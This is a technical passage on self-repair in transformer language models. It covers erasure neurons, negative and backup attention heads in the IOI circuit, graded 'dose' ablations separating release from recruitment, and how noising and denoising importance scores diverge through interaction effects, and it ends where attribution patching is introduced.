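Removing a component can cause self-repair by also removing the erasure it triggered. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3 because the neuron also stops subtracting. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda call "anti-erasure". This requires the neuron to respond to the head. If an earlier component drives both, the neuron will keep subtracting after the head is removed.

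McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP layers, so Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they identified the neuron whose direct effect rose the most. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the layer would have hidden the erasure.

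A few neurons often did a large share of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L30H8 in Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the most responsive neuron in that layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They found that repair was similarly concentrated in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

However, different neurons responded on different prompts. For L10H11, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these may be the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described. For example, a neuron that suppresses years could offset the loss of a head only when that head was predicting a year.

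Choosing the neurons that rose the most favours neurons that started low, so some of the negative starting values may come from the selection. The top few neurons also don't account for the whole layer. About 60% of the neurons hardly changed, but the other 40% changed by small amounts in both directions, so the increases among the top neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. To confirm that particular neurons cause the repair, an analyst would need to hold them at their normal outputs during the ablation and check whether the loss grows.

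### Negative heads and backup heads

In the IOI circuit, attention heads supply much of the repair, and they do it in two ways. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference before and after. If head $c$ contributed $x_c$ before and $y_c$ after, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39%. They had less to suppress without the name movers' prediction of the right name.

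The 39% applies to one task in one small model. Its denominator is a net total that includes heads whose contributions fell, so the shares of the heads that helped can add up to more than 100%.

Much of the remaining repair came from backup heads, which had no large negative effect to begin with and started to raise the right name's score. Both kinds of head change where they attend when the name movers disappear, but in opposite directions:

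| Head type | Attention to the right name after removing the name movers | Effect of attending to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Falls | Lowers its logit | Less suppression |
| Backup | Rises | Raises its logit | More copying |

McDougall and colleagues found this contrast in the weights. They calculated a name mover's output when it copies a given name, then how that output would change a later head's attention to the same name. It increased the attention of the negative heads and reduced that of the backup heads. An attention map of the damaged model could therefore be misleading on its own, because backup heads repair the answer by attending to the name more, while negative heads repair it by attending to the name less.

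Negative heads and backup heads also seem to respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues took the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the right name and removed it from the input that determines where later heads attend. The contributions of most backup heads hardly changed, so these heads seem to depend almost entirely on other information in the name movers' output, whereas negative heads rely partly on that prediction.

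Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) found a related difference in Pythia models. They removed the output of the heads that copy the correct name, but only from the input of selected later heads, so all other components still received it. The copy suppression heads suppressed less, as expected. The backup heads contributed the same amount or slightly less, though they had contributed more when the copying heads were removed from the whole model. Backup heads in Pythia therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the computation, such as how the components in between react to the removal.

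### Adding up the causes

Gupta and colleagues combined these causes into one account of the IOI task. They measure the logit difference between the two names and call the heads that copy the right name "retrieval heads". When some of these are damaged, the final loss is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost, $R$ is the release of copy suppression, $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the change due to normalisation. Any of the last three can be negative, in which case it adds to the loss. $B$ isn't a pure measure of backup heads, because it also includes erasure neurons and any breakage.

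In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), ablating ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated more heads, other components contributed at least twice as much as released suppression. This makes sense because suppression heads can restore only what they were removing, which was 0.41 logits in the intact model.

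They then compared six Pythia models, adjusting the damage so that each one lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. The table splits $B$ into heads and MLP layers:

| Model | Lost ($D$) | Released suppression ($R$) | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation ($N$) | Final loss ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
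| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models overcorrected slightly, the 410M model mainly through released suppression and the 1B and 1.4B models through other heads. The two largest models made up for only about a third of the loss.

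These averages don't show which responses the model needs, so Gupta and colleagues also held selected heads at their normal outputs and let everything after them run as usual. In the 1B model, one head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from backup heads on the prompts they used to choose it, but holding it fixed increased the final loss by only 0.10 logits. When they also held the two copy suppression heads fixed, the loss rose by 1.04 logits.

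The suppression heads probably compensate for the backup head. They continue to suppress the prediction when the backup head restores it, but if the backup head can't, they have less to suppress and so suppress less, which restores most of the answer. Freezing only one cause of repair can therefore make that cause look unimportant, so an analyst should freeze the causes together as well as separately.

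Net repair can be small even when other heads respond strongly in both directions. In the 12B model, the net response from other heads was only 0.07 logits, but holding the 34 most helpful heads fixed increased the loss by 0.30. Heads that did worse may have cancelled some of the help, or the helpful heads may also have affected later parts of the model. With both backup and suppression heads held fixed, the three largest models lost more than the damaged heads had contributed. The 2.8B model lost 1.77 logits, compared with an original deficit of 0.89.

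These results come from one task and one training run per model size, so they are too limited to show that large models don't repair themselves. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 32% for Pythia-6.9B, though they removed whole layers and tested factual recall. However, the decline with size also appeared in a test without ablation. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, the share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model.

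### The iterative inference hypothesis

None of these causes requires a model to have learned to repair damage. Normalisation causes self-repair as a side effect of its arithmetic, although Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to do it. They warn that other cases may have similarly mundane explanations, because an ablation can put a model into a state that no real text would produce.

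The iterative inference hypothesis offers a more general reason to expect such side effects. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running guess about the next token, which each layer refines. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) traces the idea to work on earlier kinds of neural network by Greff and colleagues (2017) and Jastrzebski and colleagues (2018).

If the hypothesis is right, several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first head to detect that the job is needed does it and produces a signal that it is done, so later heads don't repeat it. Ablating the first head removes this signal but not the signal that the job is needed, so a later head does the job. That head acts as it would on any text where the job was still unfinished, so it doesn't need to detect any damage.

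*Is One Layer Enough?* cites self-repair as support for this hypothesis. But if we also use the hypothesis to explain self-repair, we need other evidence to avoid arguing in a circle. Rushing and Nanda offer some:

- **Predictions build up gradually.** The logit lens shows that many components contribute to the final answer, and that a model can be fairly accurate without its last layer.
- **Some heads respond to their own output.** Rushing and Nanda added the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium back into the stream that the head reads. Its direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added a larger multiple. The head may be detecting that its job is already done.
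- **Backup heads can do the main job.** On ordinary text, the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start doing so on IOI sentences if they receive the stream as it was before the name movers acted.

The evidence from ordinary text is probably the most convincing, because it shows that backup heads also act when the model is undamaged. Giving these heads an earlier version of the residual stream is less informative, since it amounts to removing the name movers and every other component between that earlier point and the backup heads. The result for L21H1 fits the hypothesis, but other heads became stronger when they received their own output, and some showed both effects. Adding a large vector also changes the normalisation before the head, which could account for some of the effect.

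Gupta and colleagues found another pattern that looks like later layers correcting a guess. In the four smaller Pythia models, the average margin between the right and wrong names rose and then fell across the layers, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. However, the fall disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, so the pattern depends on which tokens the right name is compared with.

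There is also evidence against applying the hypothesis to the whole network. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. These heads may do such basic work that no other heads need to detect whether it has been done. S-inhibition heads are also a problem, because they belong to a circuit whose steps run in a fixed order, and a later head can't easily redo an early step.

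The hypothesis may fit later layers better than early ones. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes research by Lad and colleagues that divides a model's processing into four stages. The first two assemble tokens into words and build up features. The third combines features into candidate predictions, and the last suppresses irrelevant features to settle the answer. Only the last two look much like refining a guess. This would fit the self-repair results, since most measured repair follows ablations in the middle or later layers. But the main measure used, the direct effect, is small in early layers, so researchers could have missed repair there.

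## Testing whether repair is switched on by ablation or present all along

If later heads act on signals that ordinary text also produces, as the iterative inference hypothesis suggests, then ablation may not switch anything on. A component that contributes more after an ablation could have been idle until the ablation activated it (recruitment). Or it could already have been responding to the ablated part, usually by subtracting some of its signal, and stopped when that signal disappeared (release). Only under release would the same response occur in the intact model, where an analyst could measure it.

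### Why a single deletion can't tell them apart

Suppose head A writes 3 towards the right answer and a later head B writes nothing. After someone deletes A, B writes 1.5. At least two rules fit these facts:

| Output of A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B always writes 1.5 minus half of A's output | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B writes 1.5, but only when A's output is below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

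Deleting A shows only the first and last columns, which are the same for both rules. B's zero output in the intact model doesn't distinguish the rules either, because under the first rule two terms happen to cancel. Reducing A from 3 to 2 would be enough to tell them apart.

### A dose for the ablated component

Ahmad and colleagues designed a graded intervention of this kind and used it to argue for release. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The official language of Australia is English" and the same sentence ending in "Indonesian". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They measured the verdict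 margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens (such as "true" and "True") minus the average for the wrong verdict's.

The experiments used parts smaller than a head or a layer, called directions. Each direction writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a single number, its activation. Most were MLP neurons. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two neurons, called the core, with their values on the partner statement cut the model's total margin by 53% to 57%.

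Because a neuron's activation is one number, an analyst can set it to any point between its values on the two statements, or beyond them. Let $a$ be the core's activation on the tested statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the activation to $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

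A dose of +1 leaves the core at its normal value, and lower doses do more damage. At 0, the core is halfway between its values for the two statements and carries no information about which one the model is reading. At −1, it has the partner's value and so favours the wrong verdict. Doses below −1 exaggerate the wrong signal.

To find what a later direction contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

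1. Run the tested statement with the core at the chosen dose, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core at the same dose, and record the later direction's activation.
3. Run the tested statement again with the core still at its dose, but give the later direction the activation from step 2. Record the new margin.

The contribution $E$ is the margin from step 1 minus the margin from step 3. It is positive if the direction supports the right verdict at that dose and negative if the direction opposes it. Both margins come from a model with the same damage to its core, so the core's own loss cancels out. Unlike a direct effect, $E$ also includes whatever the direction does through later layers.

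### Counterweights and relays

For doses between +1 and −1, the range between the core's natural values on the two statements, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the direction's contribution depends on the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight. Its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, so ablating the core makes it look like repair. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. Its contribution falls when the core is ablated, which looks like downstream breakage.

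In the intact model the dose is 1, so the contribution is own + $\gamma$. These two terms can cancel, as they did for head B, and they nearly do for neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral (L24.n4907 in the paper). Its fitted line gives a contribution of 0.095 − 0.093 = 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 with a neutral core and 0.188 with the core at −1. Researchers who only deleted the core would probably describe this neuron as a dormant backup, although it also responds to small changes in the core.

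### Where the usual ablations fall

Suppose the core's activation is 4 on the tested statement and −2 on its partner. The midpoint is 1 and the contrast is −6, so zero ablation has a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −0.33, which slightly reverses the core's signal instead of just removing it. If a later direction has an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −3, its contribution moves from 1 − 3 = −2 before ablation to 1 + 1 = +2 after it. The direction seems to have switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, but both values lie on the same line.

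Other ablations of the same core give other answers:

| Ablation | Core's activation | Dose | Contribution at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +1 | −2 |
| Zero | 0 | −0.33 | +2 |
| Mean, if the average is the pair's midpoint | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Resample, from a statement like the tested one | 4 | +1 | −2 |
| Resample, from a statement like the partner | −2 | −1 | +4 |

A fixed replacement value can give different doses on the two statements. The same zero ablation has a dose of +0.33 on the partner statement, because the contrast has the opposite sign there. The law assumes equal doses in the two runs, but in an appendix Ahmad and colleagues generalise it by using the average of the two doses, which is zero here. Zeroing the core in both runs would therefore give a nested measurement of +1 instead of +2. The direction would still seem to switch sides, but in general a fixed value can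 remove the core's signal and cannot reverse it for both statements at once.

In the four models, mean ablation was close to neutral on average but not for every pair. The formula divides by the contrast, so pairs on which the core barely differs can get extreme doses, the largest with a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from other true and false statements gives a dose close to +1 or −1 with about equal probability. A dose of +1 changes almost nothing, while −1 swaps the verdict signal completely. Resampling from general text resembles zero ablation with added noise if the neuron's usual activation is near zero.

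The account by Ahmad and colleagues could explain some of the variation that led Rushing and Nanda to conclude that repair is noisy and has no single cause. Random replacement values change a component's output by random amounts, and a counterweight that responds steeply to the size of the change would turn those differences into large swings in repair. The account also fits the finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that interaction effects on IOI grow with patch distance. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested it only on true-or-false verdicts and IOI, so it remains a hypothesis for other measurements of repair.

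### What the four models showed

Ahmad and colleagues chose 97 directions whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They fixed this list before trying any doses, so they didn't select directions for how they responded to the core. Of the 81 directions that come after a core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

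The table follows one counterweight per model, with contributions added up over the true and the false statement:

| Model | Counterweight | Intact model (+1) | Core swapped (−1) | Core far beyond its natural range (−7) | Whole model's margin when intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | L23.n8972 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 | 7.78 |
| Gemma | L38.n7088 | −2.14 | +1.09 | +3.94 | 9.50 |
| Qwen | L27.n13033 | −5.74 | −1.01 | +8.73 | 18.76 |
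| Mistral | L31.n8773 | −1.52 | +0.07 | +3.17 | 11.59 |

All four neurons oppose the verdict in the intact model, as release predicts. But Qwen's neuron still opposes it when the core has its partner's value, and supports it only when the core is more extreme than that. The amount of repair also varies greatly. At a dose of −1, Gemma's neuron made up for 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% on false ones. None of Llama's 18 reliable slopes was larger than 0.032, compared with a total margin of 7.78. The count of 68 is therefore a poor guide to how much repair these directions provide.

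To test the line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The fitted lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variation at the new doses. The lines needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's average.

If a contribution switched abruptly from one constant level to another, a line fitted to the three original doses would miss at least one of the new points by about 40% of the jump. For the four neurons in the table, the largest misses were 1.4% to 7.2% of the range. These neurons were among the best fits, but the median miss across all the directions was only 9%.

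Both a quadratic curve and joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than the line did, so the test doesn't show that the response is exactly straight. The new points were also averages over hundreds of pairs. If each prompt had an abrupt switch at a different dose, the average could still change smoothly, so a stronger test would measure each prompt separately.

Other results also suggest that the coupling is a property of the model, not of one intervention. The pretrained models showed the same kind of response as their instruction-tuned versions. A very different intervention, a small perturbation trained to flip verdicts, also made many of the same directions support the verdict.

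Normalisation can't explain the changes of sign, because it multiplies all the contributions on a prompt by the same positive factor. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the response, but they checked only one neuron in each of three models. Their limit applies to swapping the core's activation, which needn't shrink the residual stream as deletion often does, so an analyst using deletion should still hold the normalisation divisor fixed.

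The weights alone partly predict how steep a slope will be. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights that each later direction uses to read the stream. A closer match tended to go with a steeper slope, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. The match has no sign, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well, as expected, since that contribution includes the slope.

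### The IOI heads and the dispute over backups

Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, using pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. The core was two of the name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Ten other heads in the circuit come in later layers, so a change to the core can reach them:

| Head | Role according to Ahmad and colleagues | Slope | Follows the law? |
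|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved response |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, slope near zero |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, slope near zero |

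The seven heads that follow the law are all counterweights. L11H10's response is curved because it depends on the core largely through L10H7, the other negative head. When Ahmad and colleagues dosed L10H7 together with the core, L11H10's response became nearly straight. The count of seven also depends on how they choose the value to swap into each later head. When they used their method for true and false statements, all ten slopes were significant, but the lines predicted new doses less accurately.

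Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour in this circuit is "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model". This is convincing for L10H7, which has by far the steepest slope and was already known to suppress whatever the name movers predict, but the evidence is weaker for the backup heads.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that ablation recruits, but their measurements show that these heads aren't fully idle. Together, the eight backups contribute +0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and +1.68 once all three name movers are removed, so as a group they already help the right answer before ablation. Such a head can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer in the intact model, so calling a component a "counterweight" doesn't imply such opposition.

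The backups' contribution grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. This is evidence against a single switch that turns on only when all three are removed. But they removed whole heads, so the experiment doesn't show how a backup responds when a name mover is only slightly weakened.

The dose experiment may also miss part of what deletion does. Exchanging the two names changes which name the core promotes, but leaves the part of its output that is common to both sentences. Even at a dose of 0, the name movers write a mixture of the two names. Deleting them also removes the common part, including any signal that a name mover has already acted. A backup that responds to the loss of that signal would hardly react to the dose. The problem arises because a head's output is a vector, and one number can't describe every way of changing it. It doesn't arise for a single neuron,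 where every possible replacement is a point on the dose axis.

L10H1 and L10H6 are good candidates for real switching because Wang and colleagues found that both act as backups, yet their slopes in the dose experiment are close to zero. The dosed core left out the third name mover, L10H0, but that can't explain the difference, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output. L10H1 and L10H6 may instead respond to the loss of the common signal, but neither study tested this.

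Gupta and colleagues separate the two effects another way, by measuring the opposition before ablation. A suppressor whose effect falls to zero can restore only as much as it was subtracting. In the intact Pythia-410M, the two copy suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the margin between the names. In Pythia-12B, two such heads subtracted only 0.2 logits, about 5% of the margin, so they could restore much less. In GPT-2 XL, the loss of copy suppression could explain less than half of the repair that followed the removal of ten heads. The rest might come from helpers that contributed more, or from opposing components outside the copy suppression group.

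### How far the claim extends

The evidence for standing coupling is strong in the cases Ahmad and colleagues measured, but apart from IOI, those cases cover only one task, with the verdict read at one token. The selection of directions also affects the results. Words about truth and falsity are easy to recognise in a direction's output weights, but a component could respond to the core without favouring any such words. We therefore can't infer from the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays how common each type is in the rest of the model.

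The law also fails outside the core's natural range, where responses usually level off. Only 10 of the 68 coupled directions stayed on their lines at doses beyond −1. Ordinary ablations often reach this region. Mean ablation put L9H6 outside the natural range on 40% of IOI pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. So for many prompts, a head's slope wouldn't be enough to predict its response to a standard ablation.

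Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may really switch on under ablation. Such a component would have almost no coupling to the core in the intact model but become active under ablation. Finding one would be evidence against their account, and their experiments don't rule out such components elsewhere.

### The measurement that would decide a case

To decide whether a particular component is recruited or released, an analyst can weaken the earlier component in small steps, starting close to its normal output, and measure the later component's contribution at each step. The contribution in the intact model and the response to the first small steps together distinguish four cases:

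| Contribution in the intact model | Response to a slight weakening | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Rises | Release of opposition |
| Near zero | Rises | Standing coupling that looks idle because two terms cancel |
| Positive | Rises | An active helper that contributes more |
| Near zero | None until the signal is much weaker | Recruitment of an idle component |

The steps should scale the earlier component's whole output towards zero as well as move it towards its value on a partner prompt, because a backup may respond only to the loss of what the two prompts share. The analyst should also plot individual prompts, because an average can hide abrupt switches. If the response is curved, it's worth repeating the test with any component in between held fixed, because the curve may come from that component, as it did for L11H10.

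## Correcting importance scores that compensation distorts

Weakening a component in small steps takes too many runs to repeat for every head in a model. Most studies score each component with a single swap between a clean and a corrupted prompt, and the score can depend heavily on the direction of the swap. Among GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, L9H9 ranks first on the IOI task by denoising and twelfth by noising. L9H6, another name mover, ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, where it looks like one of the most harmful heads in the model.

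Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the disagreement using causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the paths it takes. They show that noising and denoising measure different quantities, and that the difference between their results is itself informative.

### What noising and denoising measure

The calculation needs four runs. Let $Y(a)$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt and $Y(a')$ the logit difference on the corrupted one. $Y(a', M(a))$ comes from a corrupted run in which component $M$ has its clean output, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ from a clean run in which $M$ has its corrupted output. Then

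$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \quad \text{(denoising)}$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \quad \text{(noising)}$$

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE}$$

PIE is the pure indirect effect, NIE the natural indirect effect and INT the interaction effect. A positive PIE or NIE means the component helps. Some authors call the PIE the "natural indirect effect", so it's worth checking the formula when comparing papers.

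Both scores measure the same change in $M$, but the rest of the model is in a different state for each. The residual stream carries information past every component, so later layers always receive some input that didn't go through $M$. This input is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. The interaction effect measures how much the effect of $M$ depends on that input.

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In an OR circuit, either head is enough to make the score 1. In an AND circuit, the score is 1 only if both heads output 1. The scores for head A are:

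| Circuit | Clean run | Clean, A corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted, A clean | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Noising therefore misses the OR heads and denoising misses the AND heads, although Heimersheim and Nanda point out that both methods would find a third component that combines A and B. They compare the OR circuit to redundant backup heads and the AND circuit to heads that work in series.

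Denoising doesn't remove every kind of compensation. In the made-up model with heads A, N and B, head A writes 3 but scores 2 by denoising, because head N subtracts a third of A's output. A's score by noising is lower still, at 0.5, because head B also takes over, which it does only on the clean prompt. The interaction of −1.5 is entirely due to B, since N responds in both kinds of run and lowers both scores by the same amount.

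### The IOI heads scored both ways

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using sentences with three unrelated names as the corrupted prompts. The table gives each head's average scores, with its rank among the 144 heads in brackets:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
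| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |
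| L11H10 | Negative | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) | +0.021 |

The name movers have negative interactions, as in the OR circuit, and so do the four backups that behave most like them. These backups fall from ranks 4–12 by denoising to ranks 15–128 by noising. The published circuit has 26 heads, but an analyst who kept only the top 26 by noising would lose one of these backups and a name mover.

The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have the opposite problem. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. These heads help to detect a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has none. Restoring one head in that prompt does little because the other heads it works with aren't carrying the matching signals. The S-inhibition heads also rank higher in a clean context, and L8H6 moves from 133rd by denoising to first by noising.

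The negative heads show a third pattern, with negative scores in both directions and a positive interaction. They rank last in both directions, so both methods find them as long as the ranking uses signed scores.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a negative interaction with a higher denoising score "backup compensation", but copy suppression can produce the same pattern. In the clean run, L10H7 can suppress the name that L9H9 writes. Denoising L9H9 writes that name into a text where it usually doesn't appear, so L10H7 has no earlier copy to attend to and probably can't suppress it. Much of L9H9's interaction may therefore come from suppression. In the same experiments, ablating all three name movers changed L10H7's noising score from −1.25 to +0.27, a bigger change than for any of the heads labelled as backups.

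These are averages over prompts that vary widely. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising score was larger than the mean, so a head's average rank may not apply to a particular sentence.

### Two kinds of labelled backup

A head's interaction effect shows that its importance depends on something else in the model, but not on which component. To test a particular pair, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the two components separately and then together:

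$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{effect of ablating both} - \text{effect of A alone} - \text{effect of B alone}$$

This cross-interaction also equals the change in either component's noising score when the other is removed. Its sign convention is the reverse of the one above. The cross-interaction is +1 for two redundant heads in an OR circuit, because each matters more without the other, and −1 for two heads in an AND circuit.

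They applied this to the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled backups, treating the three name movers as one group:

| Backup head | Interaction with the rest of the model | Noising score, name movers intact | Noising score, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L9H7 | +0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
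| L11H9 | +0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H2 | +0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, barely change in importance when the name movers are ablated. L10H2 becomes six times as important, and L11H2 switches from hurting the answer to helping it. The size of a head's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't predict whether its importance will change much. L11H2 has almost no interaction but changes the most.

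L9H0's position explains its result. It is in the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third, so it receives none of their output and can't respond to their removal. The same is true of L9H7. L10H10 and L10H1 come after two of the name movers, so their results are more surprising. Wang and colleagues identified backups by their direct effects, while these scores also include the response of later layers. A head's direct contribution could grow while later heads, such as L11H10, cancel the gain.

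The same test can reveal dependence as well as redundancy. All 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative cross-interactions, as expected of heads that work in series. For a component with a negative score, a positive cross-interaction means that ablating the other component weakens its effect, not that the two are redundant. The S-inhibition heads had positive cross-interactions with both negative heads. For example, ablating L8H6 halved L10H7's harmful effect, from −1.25 to −0.62.

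Measuring cross-interactions can also correct an account of a circuit. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had described the first few MLP layers as mostly a chain. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This suggests that the two layers partly do the same job, so scoring them one at a time understates their combined importance.

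### When the two directions agree

An AND circuit behaves like the product $Y = xy$, and an OR circuit like $Y = x + y - xy$. The $xy$ term makes the effect of $x$ depend on $y$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues generalise this to a real model:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the later computation, or its departure from linearity. The interaction is small if either change is small or if the later layers are nearly linear over the range between the two prompts.

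The similarity of the prompts made a large difference in practice. The table shows how closely the noising and denoising rankings agreed in GPT-2 Small, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changed | 0.603 |
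| Greater-Than | The starting year's last two digits changed to 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three new names, none repeated | 0.509 |

Agreement was even worse in some larger models. It fell to 0.15 on IOI with three names in GPT-2 Medium, and to 0.10 on Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

Using more similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but it can also hide the heads that detect repetition. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 heads ranked by noising. One of them, L5H5, ranked second when the corrupted prompt used three names.

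Artificial test models can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Tracr compiles simple programs into transformers whose circuits are known. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction effect was practically zero, because Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. A method that ignores interactions could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### Attribution patching

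Both kinds of score need a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate based on the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as a component's output changes:

$$\hat I(n) = (n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

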